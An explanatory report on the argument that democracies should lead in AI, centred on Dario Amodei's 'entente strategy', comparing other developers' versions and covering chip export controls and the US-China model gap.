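# AI abundance and democratic victory: the argument that democracies should lead in AI, prevail over authoritarian rivals and share the benefits

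## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that democracies must lead in the technology. They say this lead would protect democratic countries from authoritarian rivals, above all China, and greatly increase health and wealth. Democracies could then offer other countries a share of these gains, which would win those countries over, isolate the rivals and in time spread freedom. The companies differ over what to promise and to whom. The best-known version of the argument is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

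Most of the essay is about what could go right: the end of most diseases, cures for mental illness, an escape from poverty. Amodei is more anxious in the passage on peace and governance. Democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, he writes there, because the thought of authoritarian governments armed with it is too terrible to contemplate. His "current guess" at the best way to secure that upper hand is an "entente strategy", a name he shares with a paper then forthcoming from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. He does not number his steps, but there are seven of them:

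1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain and scaling up quickly.
2. The coalition blocks or delays its adversaries' access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them.
3. The coalition uses its AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
4. It offers the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to a widening circle of countries, which in return support its strategy to promote democracy. (He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology.)
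5. The remaining rivals, isolated and outmatched, decide that they would do better to take the same bargain: stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.
6. With the most powerful AI in democratic hands, free information and rising living standards gradually tilt politics towards democracy everywhere, including inside the autocracies.
7. The leading states themselves stay free throughout.

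The essay covers the first five steps in a single paragraph. Amodei is more hesitant about the sixth, claiming only "some optimism" and expecting a long fight that the democratic side could lose. In 2024 he hardly argues for the seventh, which he more or less takes for granted. He writes about improving democracies, for instance with AI that helps judges to be impartial or helps citizens get the public services the law already promises them. He later addressed the danger directly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), warning that AI weapons and surveillance need so few people to run them that a democratic government could turn them on its own population.

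In step 5, a rival that accepts the bargain must stop competing with the democracies, but Amodei leaves open whether it must also make political reforms at home. Domestic change comes in step 6, once democracies supply information and AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor. A ruler who foresees step 6 has an excellent reason to reject the bargain in step 5, and the essay does not resolve this problem.

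### Powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the more common term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he finds imprecise. *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, in Arena Magazine, notes that others might call the same thing AGI, or even "artificial superintelligence". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification where necessary, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The chips that trained the model can afterwards run millions of copies, each thinking and acting at ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate jobs or together. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

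In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he repeated the definition and said such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further off.

He does not think a country of geniuses could do everything at once. Experiments take time, useful data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow change, and physics sets limits. His forecast for medicine (50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years) already allows for such delays. They should also apply to step 3, since people must build and test weapons too, but in 2024 he did not estimate how fast a lead in AI would become a lead in arms. The 2026 essay is more concrete about the means: swarms of autonomous drones, AI that can break into almost any computer system, and AI that advises on strategy.

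### Why chips matter

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers train one by running vast amounts of data through a network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. This takes an enormous amount of calculation, which developers do on specialised chips in large data centres. The industry calls this computing power "compute".

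Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems improve predictably, on nearly every measurable cognitive skill, as developers add compute and training tasks. If the pattern continues, whoever has the most chips has a good chance of having the best model. They can also run more copies of it, so a country that cannot buy chips is at a disadvantage in both the quality of its models and the number of copies it can run.

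Chips are a good thing to withhold because so few firms can supply them. Oil has many sellers, but several layers of AI production are controlled by monopolies, near-monopolies or duopolies, and buyers have no near-term substitute, according to *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip). Nearly every state, democracies included, therefore depends on foreign suppliers for something. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that no single democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and they recommended a coalition that pools land, electricity, capital and supply chains. Step 1 therefore needs a coalition for practical as well as political reasons.

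Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, in this case advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei's case for them is partly about timing. In January 2026 he described chips and chip-making tools as "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and judged China to be several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. He also expected the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. If both estimates are right, the controls would limit China during the critical period. If powerful AI takes fifteen years rather than three, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and step 2 would help the coalition far less.

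### Open weights and recursive improvement

How long a lead in AI lasts depends partly on whether companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A company that sells access to a private model over the internet can cut off a customer, but it can't take back weights it has published. Once the weights are public, a rival can use a model it couldn't have trained itself, though it still needs chips to run it. A country that can download a good model for free also has less reason to join a coalition in return for one. Competitors can imitate private models too. The oiip paper describes an intensifying contest between firms that guard their most advanced capabilities and competitors that try to reproduce them more cheaply.

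Recursive improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, favours the leader. It has partly begun. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But code is only one part of a new model, and in January he had estimated that AI might be able to build its own successor unaided in one or two years at the earliest.

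Amodei's view of what follows from this has shifted. In 2024 he wrote in a footnote that AI would probably help to build stronger AI, but with less effect than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would hold progress back. By January 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader keeps extending its lead and others may find it hard to catch up. Both views could be true if AI itself improves quickly while its effects on factories and hospitals come slowly. Recursive improvement could also explain how democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, which he hoped for in 2024 without saying how it would happen. It would work just as well for China if China got there first, and this is the main reason he gives for urgency.

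### The benefits on offer

The incentive offered in step 4 is large. Amodei thinks perhaps half of the benefits of the medical advances could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth in the developing world, which he writes would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. From his starting figure of about $2,000 a head, ten years of such growth gives a little over $12,000 if the population stays level, which is about right for China, but five years gives only $5,000. He says he is much less confident about growth than about medicine.

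He also treats these benefits in two different ways in the same essay. In the chapter on poverty, he presents sharing them as a duty and writes that leaving the developing world behind would be "a terrible moral failure". In the chapter on governance, the coalition gives out the same benefits "in exchange for" political support. One can perhaps do both, by giving away vaccines and bargaining over the rest, but he does not say which benefits should be given freely and which should be exchanged for support.

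### "Eternal 1991"

If the strategy works, Amodei writes, the result could optimistically be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand and "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, leaving the United States and its allies without a serious rival. In *Have we reached the end of history?* (1989), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested that the world might be witnessing the end point of humanity's ideological evolution, with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He thought liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas, and he did not mean that events would stop.

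Amodei takes from Fukuyama the hope that liberal democracy will prevail, but gives a different reason for it. Fukuyama argued that people would run out of better ideas. Under the entente strategy, democracies prevail through better AI and stronger armies, and their ideas spread as a result.

Fukuyama himself gives little support to the idea that a new technology could make the democratic victory of 1991 permanent. He told the podcaster Joseph Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* that technology drives history, so history cannot end unless technological development does. He also gave an example that is a reason for caution about step 6. People once expected the internet to strengthen democracy by spreading information, and therefore power. It did spread information, but in his view it also destroyed the shared stock of facts that democracies need.

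Fukuyama also has doubts about step 4. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, a column for the magazine Persuasion, he responds to an AI engineer's suggestion that AGI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. He replies that engineers already know what a good water system looks like. The obstacles are residents who don't want to pay more, unions that fear for jobs, finance ministers with other priorities and, in some places, armed gangs that resell water. Amodei would concede a good deal of this, since he lists human constraints among the things that limit intelligence. He and Fukuyama disagree about how far a very capable adviser could get around those constraints.

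The physicist Max Tegmark soon responded to the phrase "eternal 1991" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and predicted an "eternal 1984" instead, with a machine as Big Brother.

### No help from the technology itself

Amodei points out that similar hopes have been disappointed before. At the start of the twentieth century people thought they had put war behind them. The triumph of liberal democracy that Fukuyama predicted has not happened yet. American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China, and it "very much didn't". The internet may have helped autocrats more than their opponents. Amodei therefore sees "no strong reason" to think AI will inherently advance democracy and peace in the way he expects it to advance health. AI can serve either side of a conflict, and if anything he thinks it favours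 autocrats, because it is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much better. He concludes that anyone who wants AI to favour democracy will "have to fight for that outcome".

This is why the lead matters so much to his argument. His optimism in step 6, that AI may come to favour democracy everywhere, depends on democracies already controlling the most powerful systems. Without steps 1 to 5, he sees AI's effect on democracy as neutral at best. Parity would not satisfy him either. In the 2026 essay, he fears that if several powers had powerful AI and none could defeat the others, each autocracy among them could still repress its own people with little prospect of overthrow.

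"How a coalition would gain and keep a lead" covers steps 1 and 2, and "How rivals respond, and the case for slowing down" covers steps 3 and 5. The sections on the Cold War precedents, the current offers, and the response of the Global South and non-aligned states relate to step 4. The sections on information and prosperity as threats to autocracy and on AI as a tool of authoritarian control relate to step 6. "Freedom inside the leading states" covers step 7, and "Whether the benefits depend on winning" examines the premise behind all seven steps.

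## How the developers' versions differ

Amodei was not the first to make this argument, and others who make it want different things from a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, four months before *Machines of Loving Grace*. He was a researcher whom OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dismissed that spring. In July two chief executives published essays within two days of each other. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote *Who will control the future of AI?* in the Washington Post. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska published a book, *The Technological Republic*, in February 2025. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, has made his case mainly in speeches, interviews and calls with investors.

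The developers' recommendations tend to match their business interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to private models, while Meta was giving away its Llama models in 2024. Palantir sells to armies and intelligence agencies, and Nvidia sells the chips that most of the others need. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund focused on AI. These interests don't show that any of them is wrong or insincere, but they may help explain their disagreements about chips, model weights and weapons.

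### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner thinks the lead will decide whether the free world survives. He expects "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than the most capable people, and writes in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that it will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thinks a lead of a couple of years might be enough, and compares the mismatch to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army with few losses of its own. He also argues that a country comfortably ahead can give up some months of its lead to make the technology safe, which it could hardly do in a close race.

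Karp and Zamiska care most about deterrence. They believe that AI weapons will soon deter enemies as nuclear weapons did in the Cold War, and that Silicon Valley has wasted its best engineers on photo-sharing and advertising. They adopt the political scientist Samuel Huntington's view that the West won the world through its skill at organised violence, not through better ideas. On this they differ sharply from Fukuyama. They say little about the cures and economic growth that take up most of Amodei's 2024 essay.

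Altman writes more about rules and values. In a passage that Losey (2024) quotes in *The Future of AI*, Altman argues that either the United States and its allies will spread AI and its benefits around the world, or governments that do not share their values will use it to entrench and extend their power, with no third possibility. He mentions spying and cyberweapons but does not explain how a lead in AI would produce a stronger army.

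For Zuckerberg and Huang, leading means setting the standard that everyone else builds on. Zuckerberg wants that standard to be open models from American companies, while Huang wants it to be Nvidia's chips and the programming tools that go with them.

The developers also differ about how long a lead needs to be, or could be. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg in July 2024 that he doubted the United States could stay five or ten years ahead of China, and that a permanent lead of six to eight months was a reasonable goal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for that year, sets a target of 12 to 24 months. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that a country facing a rival three years ahead of it in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's target is shorter than that, so reaching it would not by itself give the coalition the kind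 of superiority he describes.

### Who may join, and at what price

Altman told Axios (2024), the day before his article appeared, that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists the four things he asked for: strong security at AI companies, far more data centres and power stations, a clear trade policy for AI, and new international bodies to set norms. On the last point, he suggested an investment fund to help countries that accept democratic rules for AI build up their own computing power. He also wanted developers in those countries to have easy access to American open models.

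In 2025 OpenAI turned his contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI into a policy label, "democratic AI", when it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building data centres with foreign governments. The company defined the phrase by three examples: people choose for themselves how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. Under this definition a country's system of government matters less than how it uses the technology, so a monarchy could in principle qualify.

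Aschenbrenner proposes two circles of countries, each based on a precedent from the nuclear age. The inner circle follows the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. The United States would build superintelligence with Britain, the East Asian allies that make chips, and other close democratic partners. The outer circle follows Atoms for Peace and includes non-democracies. Its members would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody will use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up building their own and accept limits on uses that could be both civilian and military.

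Amodei set out the most detailed terms in June 2026. Members of his proposed coalition would share chips and chip-making machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules so that companies face compatible standards everywhere, and approve AI-designed drugs by similar procedures so that patients get them sooner. They would defend each other with AI-guided drones, cyberdefence and shared intelligence, and help each other through any wave of unemployment. Every member would have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, but would otherwise keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow once they were ready to meet the standards.

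The conditions for sharing in the benefits therefore vary a good deal. Amodei asks a government to limit what it does to its own citizens, and Aschenbrenner asks it not to build a rival system. Karp and Zamiska focus on existing alliances, especially among Western countries, and say little about what outsiders might get. Huang asks for payment, while Zuckerberg asks for almost nothing, since Llama's licence mainly restricts very large companies and some harmful uses.

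### What becomes of the rival

Aschenbrenner addresses a question that Amodei left open in 2024, which is why a ruler would accept a bargain that also threatens his hold on power. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he writes, Washington should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI in exchange for its peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody interferes in their internal affairs. He hopes this would also discourage a desperate attack on Western data centres. An autocrat could accept this bargain much more easily, but it gives up the political change that Amodei hopes for inside the autocracies, since the Chinese Communist Party would stay in power with American help.

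Altman writes that the world will have to engage with China and keep up a dialogue about norms, and he says nothing about China's political future. Karp and Zamiska want rivals to be afraid to attack. Zuckerberg and Huang expect competition to continue indefinitely, and neither proposes to end it.

Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Zuckerberg write less about limits on the leading states. Amodei wants firm legal limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home (see "Freedom inside the leading states"). Aschenbrenner would put the final stage of AI development under the American government and trusts the constitution to restrain it, mainly because he trusts private companies less. Zuckerberg thinks the wide release of AI models is itself a safeguard, because it keeps power from concentrating in a few firms.

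### The versions side by side

The entry for Amodei follows his essays of 2026, and the entry for Altman includes what OpenAI proposed in 2025.

| | Who belongs | What the lead is for | Deny or sell to rivals | Offer to others | End state for the rival | Limits on leading states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Democracies, then any state that meets the standards | Military superiority, bargaining power, time for safety | Deny chips, chip-making machines and data centres | Chips, medicines, growth, mutual defence | Joins on the coalition's terms, or faces containment | Bans on mass surveillance and propaganda at home |
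| Altman | "Like-minded" countries under US leadership | Setting rules and spreading values | Deny to China | Access to AI, open models, money for computing power | Dialogue on norms; otherwise open | No use of AI by governments to amass control |
| Aschenbrenner | Close allies inside, a wider group outside | Survival, time for safety | Deny, and guard company secrets closely | Peaceful benefits, a promise not to attack | Accepts a deal and keeps its own system | Existing constitutional checks |
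| Karp and Zamiska | The United States and its allies | Deterrence | Deny AI for the battlefield | Mainly protection | Deterred | Little discussed |
| Zuckerberg | Anyone | American open models as the standard | Publish the models; secrecy would fail | Free models | Continued competition | Wide release prevents concentration of power |
| Huang (Nvidia) | Any lawful customer | American chips and tools as the standard | Sell | Chips and tools at a price | Builds on American technology | None proposed |

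### Refuse China, or sell to it

Most of the developers would supply American technology to friendly countries, but they disagree about China. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to keep advanced American chips from it. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on AI policy, OpenAI proposed sorting countries into three tiers, with China and a few states close to it in the tier that gets nothing.

Huang's case against denial starts with AI programmers, who learn one chipmaker's tools and write programs that run best on its chips, so their customers buy those chips too. The industry calls all the layers, from the chips up through the programming tools to the models and the services that run on them, a "technology stack." Huang told investors in May 2025 that half of the world's AI researchers were in China, so the platform that wins there is well placed to lead everywhere. He said China already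 had AI, and the only question was whether it would run on American technology. He called export controls a failure that same month. In his view, they protect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from American competition at home and make them stronger abroad.

Some American officials made a version of this argument. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should hold back its best chips but sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to the American technology stack.

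In January 2026, Amodei replied by mockingly comparing the sale of AI chips to China so that "America wins" to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also argued that the sales cannot get China addicted to American chips, because its government is determined to have its own chip industry whatever the United States does. Building that industry will take many years, and American sales in the meantime only help China's AI companies. He added that he would oppose the sales even if powerful AI were much further off than he expects.

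Five months later he argued that people support selling chips widely because they remember the internet and telecommunications, and so treat each new technology as an instrument of trade policy. He thinks AI is more like nuclear weapons, because it may become the main source of a country's military and economic power. He asks the reader to imagine 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production and weapons research. Selling a rival the chips for such a workforce would bring in some money but also strengthen the rival's military.

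In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic responds to Huang by arguing that American export controls can't be the reason China wants its own chips, because China launched its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* and its national chip fund years before them. It adds that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling despite the money. Anthropic also argues that selling chips to China could lose American companies their markets in the rest of the world. If Chinese firms can run their services on American chips, Huawei can put its spare older chips into cheap data centres across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Huang, by contrast, thinks the lack of American chips in China gives Huawei its large home market, and with it the scale to sell abroad.

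Huang also told investors that Washington had based its policy on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, which he thinks is now plainly wrong. On the military danger, he told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would avoid American chips because the United States could cut off the supply at any time. He puts the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and says sales there would bring jobs and tax revenue to the United States.

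This disagreement rests on different expectations about timing. Programmers' habits take years to build and bring benefits slowly, so Huang's strategy suits a world in which AI spreads like earlier kinds of computing. Amodei expects the decisive period to be over before those habits would matter. Huang also measures success by who uses American products, while Amodei measures it by who has the most capable models and the most copies of them.

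Amodei has also had to defend his motives, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys large numbers of chips. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025), he denied trying to manipulate the chip market and said Anthropic takes the same position at every layer of the stack. He singled out chips because he thinks the American side's advantage is clearest there.

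Anthropic and the Trump administration differ less on AI policy toward countries other than China than their rhetoric suggests. Anthropic welcomed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promotes exports of American AI technology, though in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* it called strict export controls a crucial next step. In its 2026 paper, the company urges the administration to get American infrastructure into other countries before Chinese suppliers install theirs. Amodei is wary, however, of very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, because a government could seize the building and use the AI inside it for its own purposes.

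Zuckerberg opposes keeping models closed, an issue that divides developers differently from the dispute over chips. He argues that closing American models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and a stolen model fits on a thumb drive. Instead, he says, a few large companies and America's adversaries would probably have the best models, while universities and start-ups would not. Anthropic objects that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, including those that stop it from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Zuckerberg has since become more cautious, writing in a July 2025 letter on superintelligence that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

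### How Amodei's position moved

In 2024 Amodei's entente strategy relied about equally on reward and threat. He barely discussed what the coalition would do if the rival refused, or how long a temporary lead would need to last.

The part of the argument about the threat from authoritarian rivals grew first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems, and Amodei responded with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If China could get millions of chips, he wrote, there would be two AI superpowers, and China might direct more of its effort to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models to themselves, at least for a while. He argued that enforcement of export controls would largely determine which of these happened. On the podcast ChinaTalk soon afterwards, he was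 asked how this fitted with his belief that AI would help humanity in general.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a year later, is mostly about danger, and in it Amodei barely mentions the offer to rivals. He calls blocking the sale of chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important action available. He also gives a new reason for seeking a lead, one that Aschenbrenner had already proposed. Denying chips to autocracies would slow them for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully while still staying ahead. He doesn't think the delay can last longer.

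He also went further on the rival's politics. He proposed an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and suggested that some uses of AI for surveillance, propaganda and attack should count as crimes against humanity. He then described a stronger view, without quite endorsing it. Just as industrialisation made feudalism unworkable, powerful AI might lead people to conclude that autocracy is "simply not a form of government" they can accept. Raising this view still gives a rival government even less reason to trust the bargain of 2024.

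The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the January essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. That is a fair judgement of Amodei's aims, since he wanted democracies ahead in both 2024 and 2026, but he changed how he proposed to treat governments that stay outside.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* renewed the offer in June 2026 with more conditions. The 2024 essay had asked a country only for its support, whereas this version asks for safeguards against AI-powered repression within the country's own borders. Amodei does not require elections. He says it is important that the most powerful nations be democracies, "or at least" that strong protections against such repression exist, which is milder than the view he suggested in January. An autocracy that gave up AI surveillance of its citizens could apparently join, though autocratic governments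 may be especially unwilling to do that.

Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. If some regimes stay out and go on repressing their people, he thinks the coalition should "contain and outcompete" them. The new essay does not repeat the phrase "eternal 1991". The Decoder, a German outlet that covers AI, headlined its report *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei had already written in 2024 that the world seemed to be heading for a second Cold War. In June he still wanted the coalition to move fast, but by September he was arguing that the whole industry should slow down. The section "How rivals respond, and the case for slowing down" covers this change.

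## How a coalition would gain and keep a lead

A coalition of democracies can try to build AI faster than its rivals and try to slow them down. Both methods depend on the few companies that can supply advanced chips, nearly all of which are in the United States or in countries friendly to it.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most AI developers want, and AMD and Google design the main alternatives. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones. It needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the most precise kind. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest.

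The United States depends on its allies in AI as much as they depend on it. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), American industry needs lithography systems, wafers, memory and production equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea, while they need American processors and AI models. Washington cannot keep chip-making tools from China unless its allies help or it puts pressure on them. Its main legal means is the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

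China can also withhold materials. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics, and then suspended the ban. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, just as China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures against new American chip rules. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains, exists partly to reduce this kind of dependence.

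### How the controls work and how they have changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires companies to get a licence before selling chips above a set performance limit to Chinese buyers. The government introduced these controls in 2022 and tightened them in 2023, and each time Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China that stayed within the limit. In 2025 the government required a licence even for one of these weaker chips, the H20, but later reversed that decision.

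A much larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, two generations behind its newest, Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation in between. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse H200 licences and began to consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Independent testers there had to check the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

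Few H200s reached the Chinese mainland. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first arrived in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and did not explain why.

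Nvidia has not published the number of H200s it sold. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources as saying that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If these figures are right, tens of thousands of the chips probably reached the mainland. Even at $10,000 apiece, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $6 billion, so the quarter's sales can't include most of them.

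In 2026, then, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. This counts against Howard Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and it fits Amodei's reply that China would build its own chip industry regardless.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips instead of buying them. The 2023 rules did not clearly cover Chinese firms that used chips in someone else's data centre abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

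A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this trade. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200s. The rule also covers chips already in place if the data centre later begins to serve such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sales to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries need licences too, with an exception for American companies there.

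Washington loosened its controls in January and tightened them in November the same year. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. Amodei expects the critical period for AI to last several years, and the coalition would need more consistent controls to limit China for that long.

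### From chips to capability

Developers use computing power to run experiments, train models and serve customers. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment explain how these uses reinforce each other. A company that opens a data centre sooner can train and experiment more. Its better model then brings in customers and revenue, and gives its researchers better tools for building the next one. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. They also estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 in Germany. They call for democracies to move ahead relative to their rivals, not for faster AI development overall.

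The American advantage in resources is very large. The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, according to a Carnegie estimate, and the European Union less than 5%. American computing power in late 2026 was roughly 16 times China's, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, quoted by Brookings, estimates American private investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and China's at $12.4 billion, a ratio of more than 23. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money, so the real ratio is smaller.

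An advantage of 16 to 1 in chips gives American models a much smaller advantage in quality, because under the scaling laws each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers. A single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips, so a Chinese developer with relatively few can concentrate them on one model.

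### The gap in models

In 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and reports that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. In July Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* judged that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at least four months behind and probably six. 80,000 Hours estimates the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could reach nine months.

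One prominent estimate suggests a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models were only 3% behind on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. But a percentage gap on a test can't be converted into months, and a test may no longer separate the leading models well when they all score highly.

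Harder tests show larger differences. In July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested models on 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the models will do less for the public than they did in the test.

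Many of these estimates measure how far open-weight models trail private ones, because most leading Chinese developers publish their best models, but this gap is only a rough guide to China's position. It could overstate China's lag, because a company or the armed forces might have a better unpublished model, or understate it, because developers can prepare their models for well-known tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than in the company's own report, and Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is probably less useful in practice than its scores suggest. American companies also test new models privately before releasing them, so a comparison of released models leaves out part of their lead. The gap also doesn't measure how many copies of a model China has the chips to run.

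### What a lag is worth

A lag in months is easier to picture as a difference in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index, and the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag is about 5 points.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, a model four months behind the leader can do tasks half as long, such as a one-day job when the leader's model can do a two-day job. A lag of *m* months equals about 14.5 × *m*/12 points on Epoch's index, and a factor of 2 to the power *m*/4 in task length.

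| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Points on Epoch's index | Difference in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Low end of the 2026 estimates | 5 | 2 times |
| 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours' estimate | 8 | 3 times |
| 12 months | Low end of Anthropic's target | 14 to 15 | 8 times |
| 24 months | High end of Anthropic's target | 28 to 30 | 64 times |
| 36 months | Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and Marines | 42 to 45 | 512 times |

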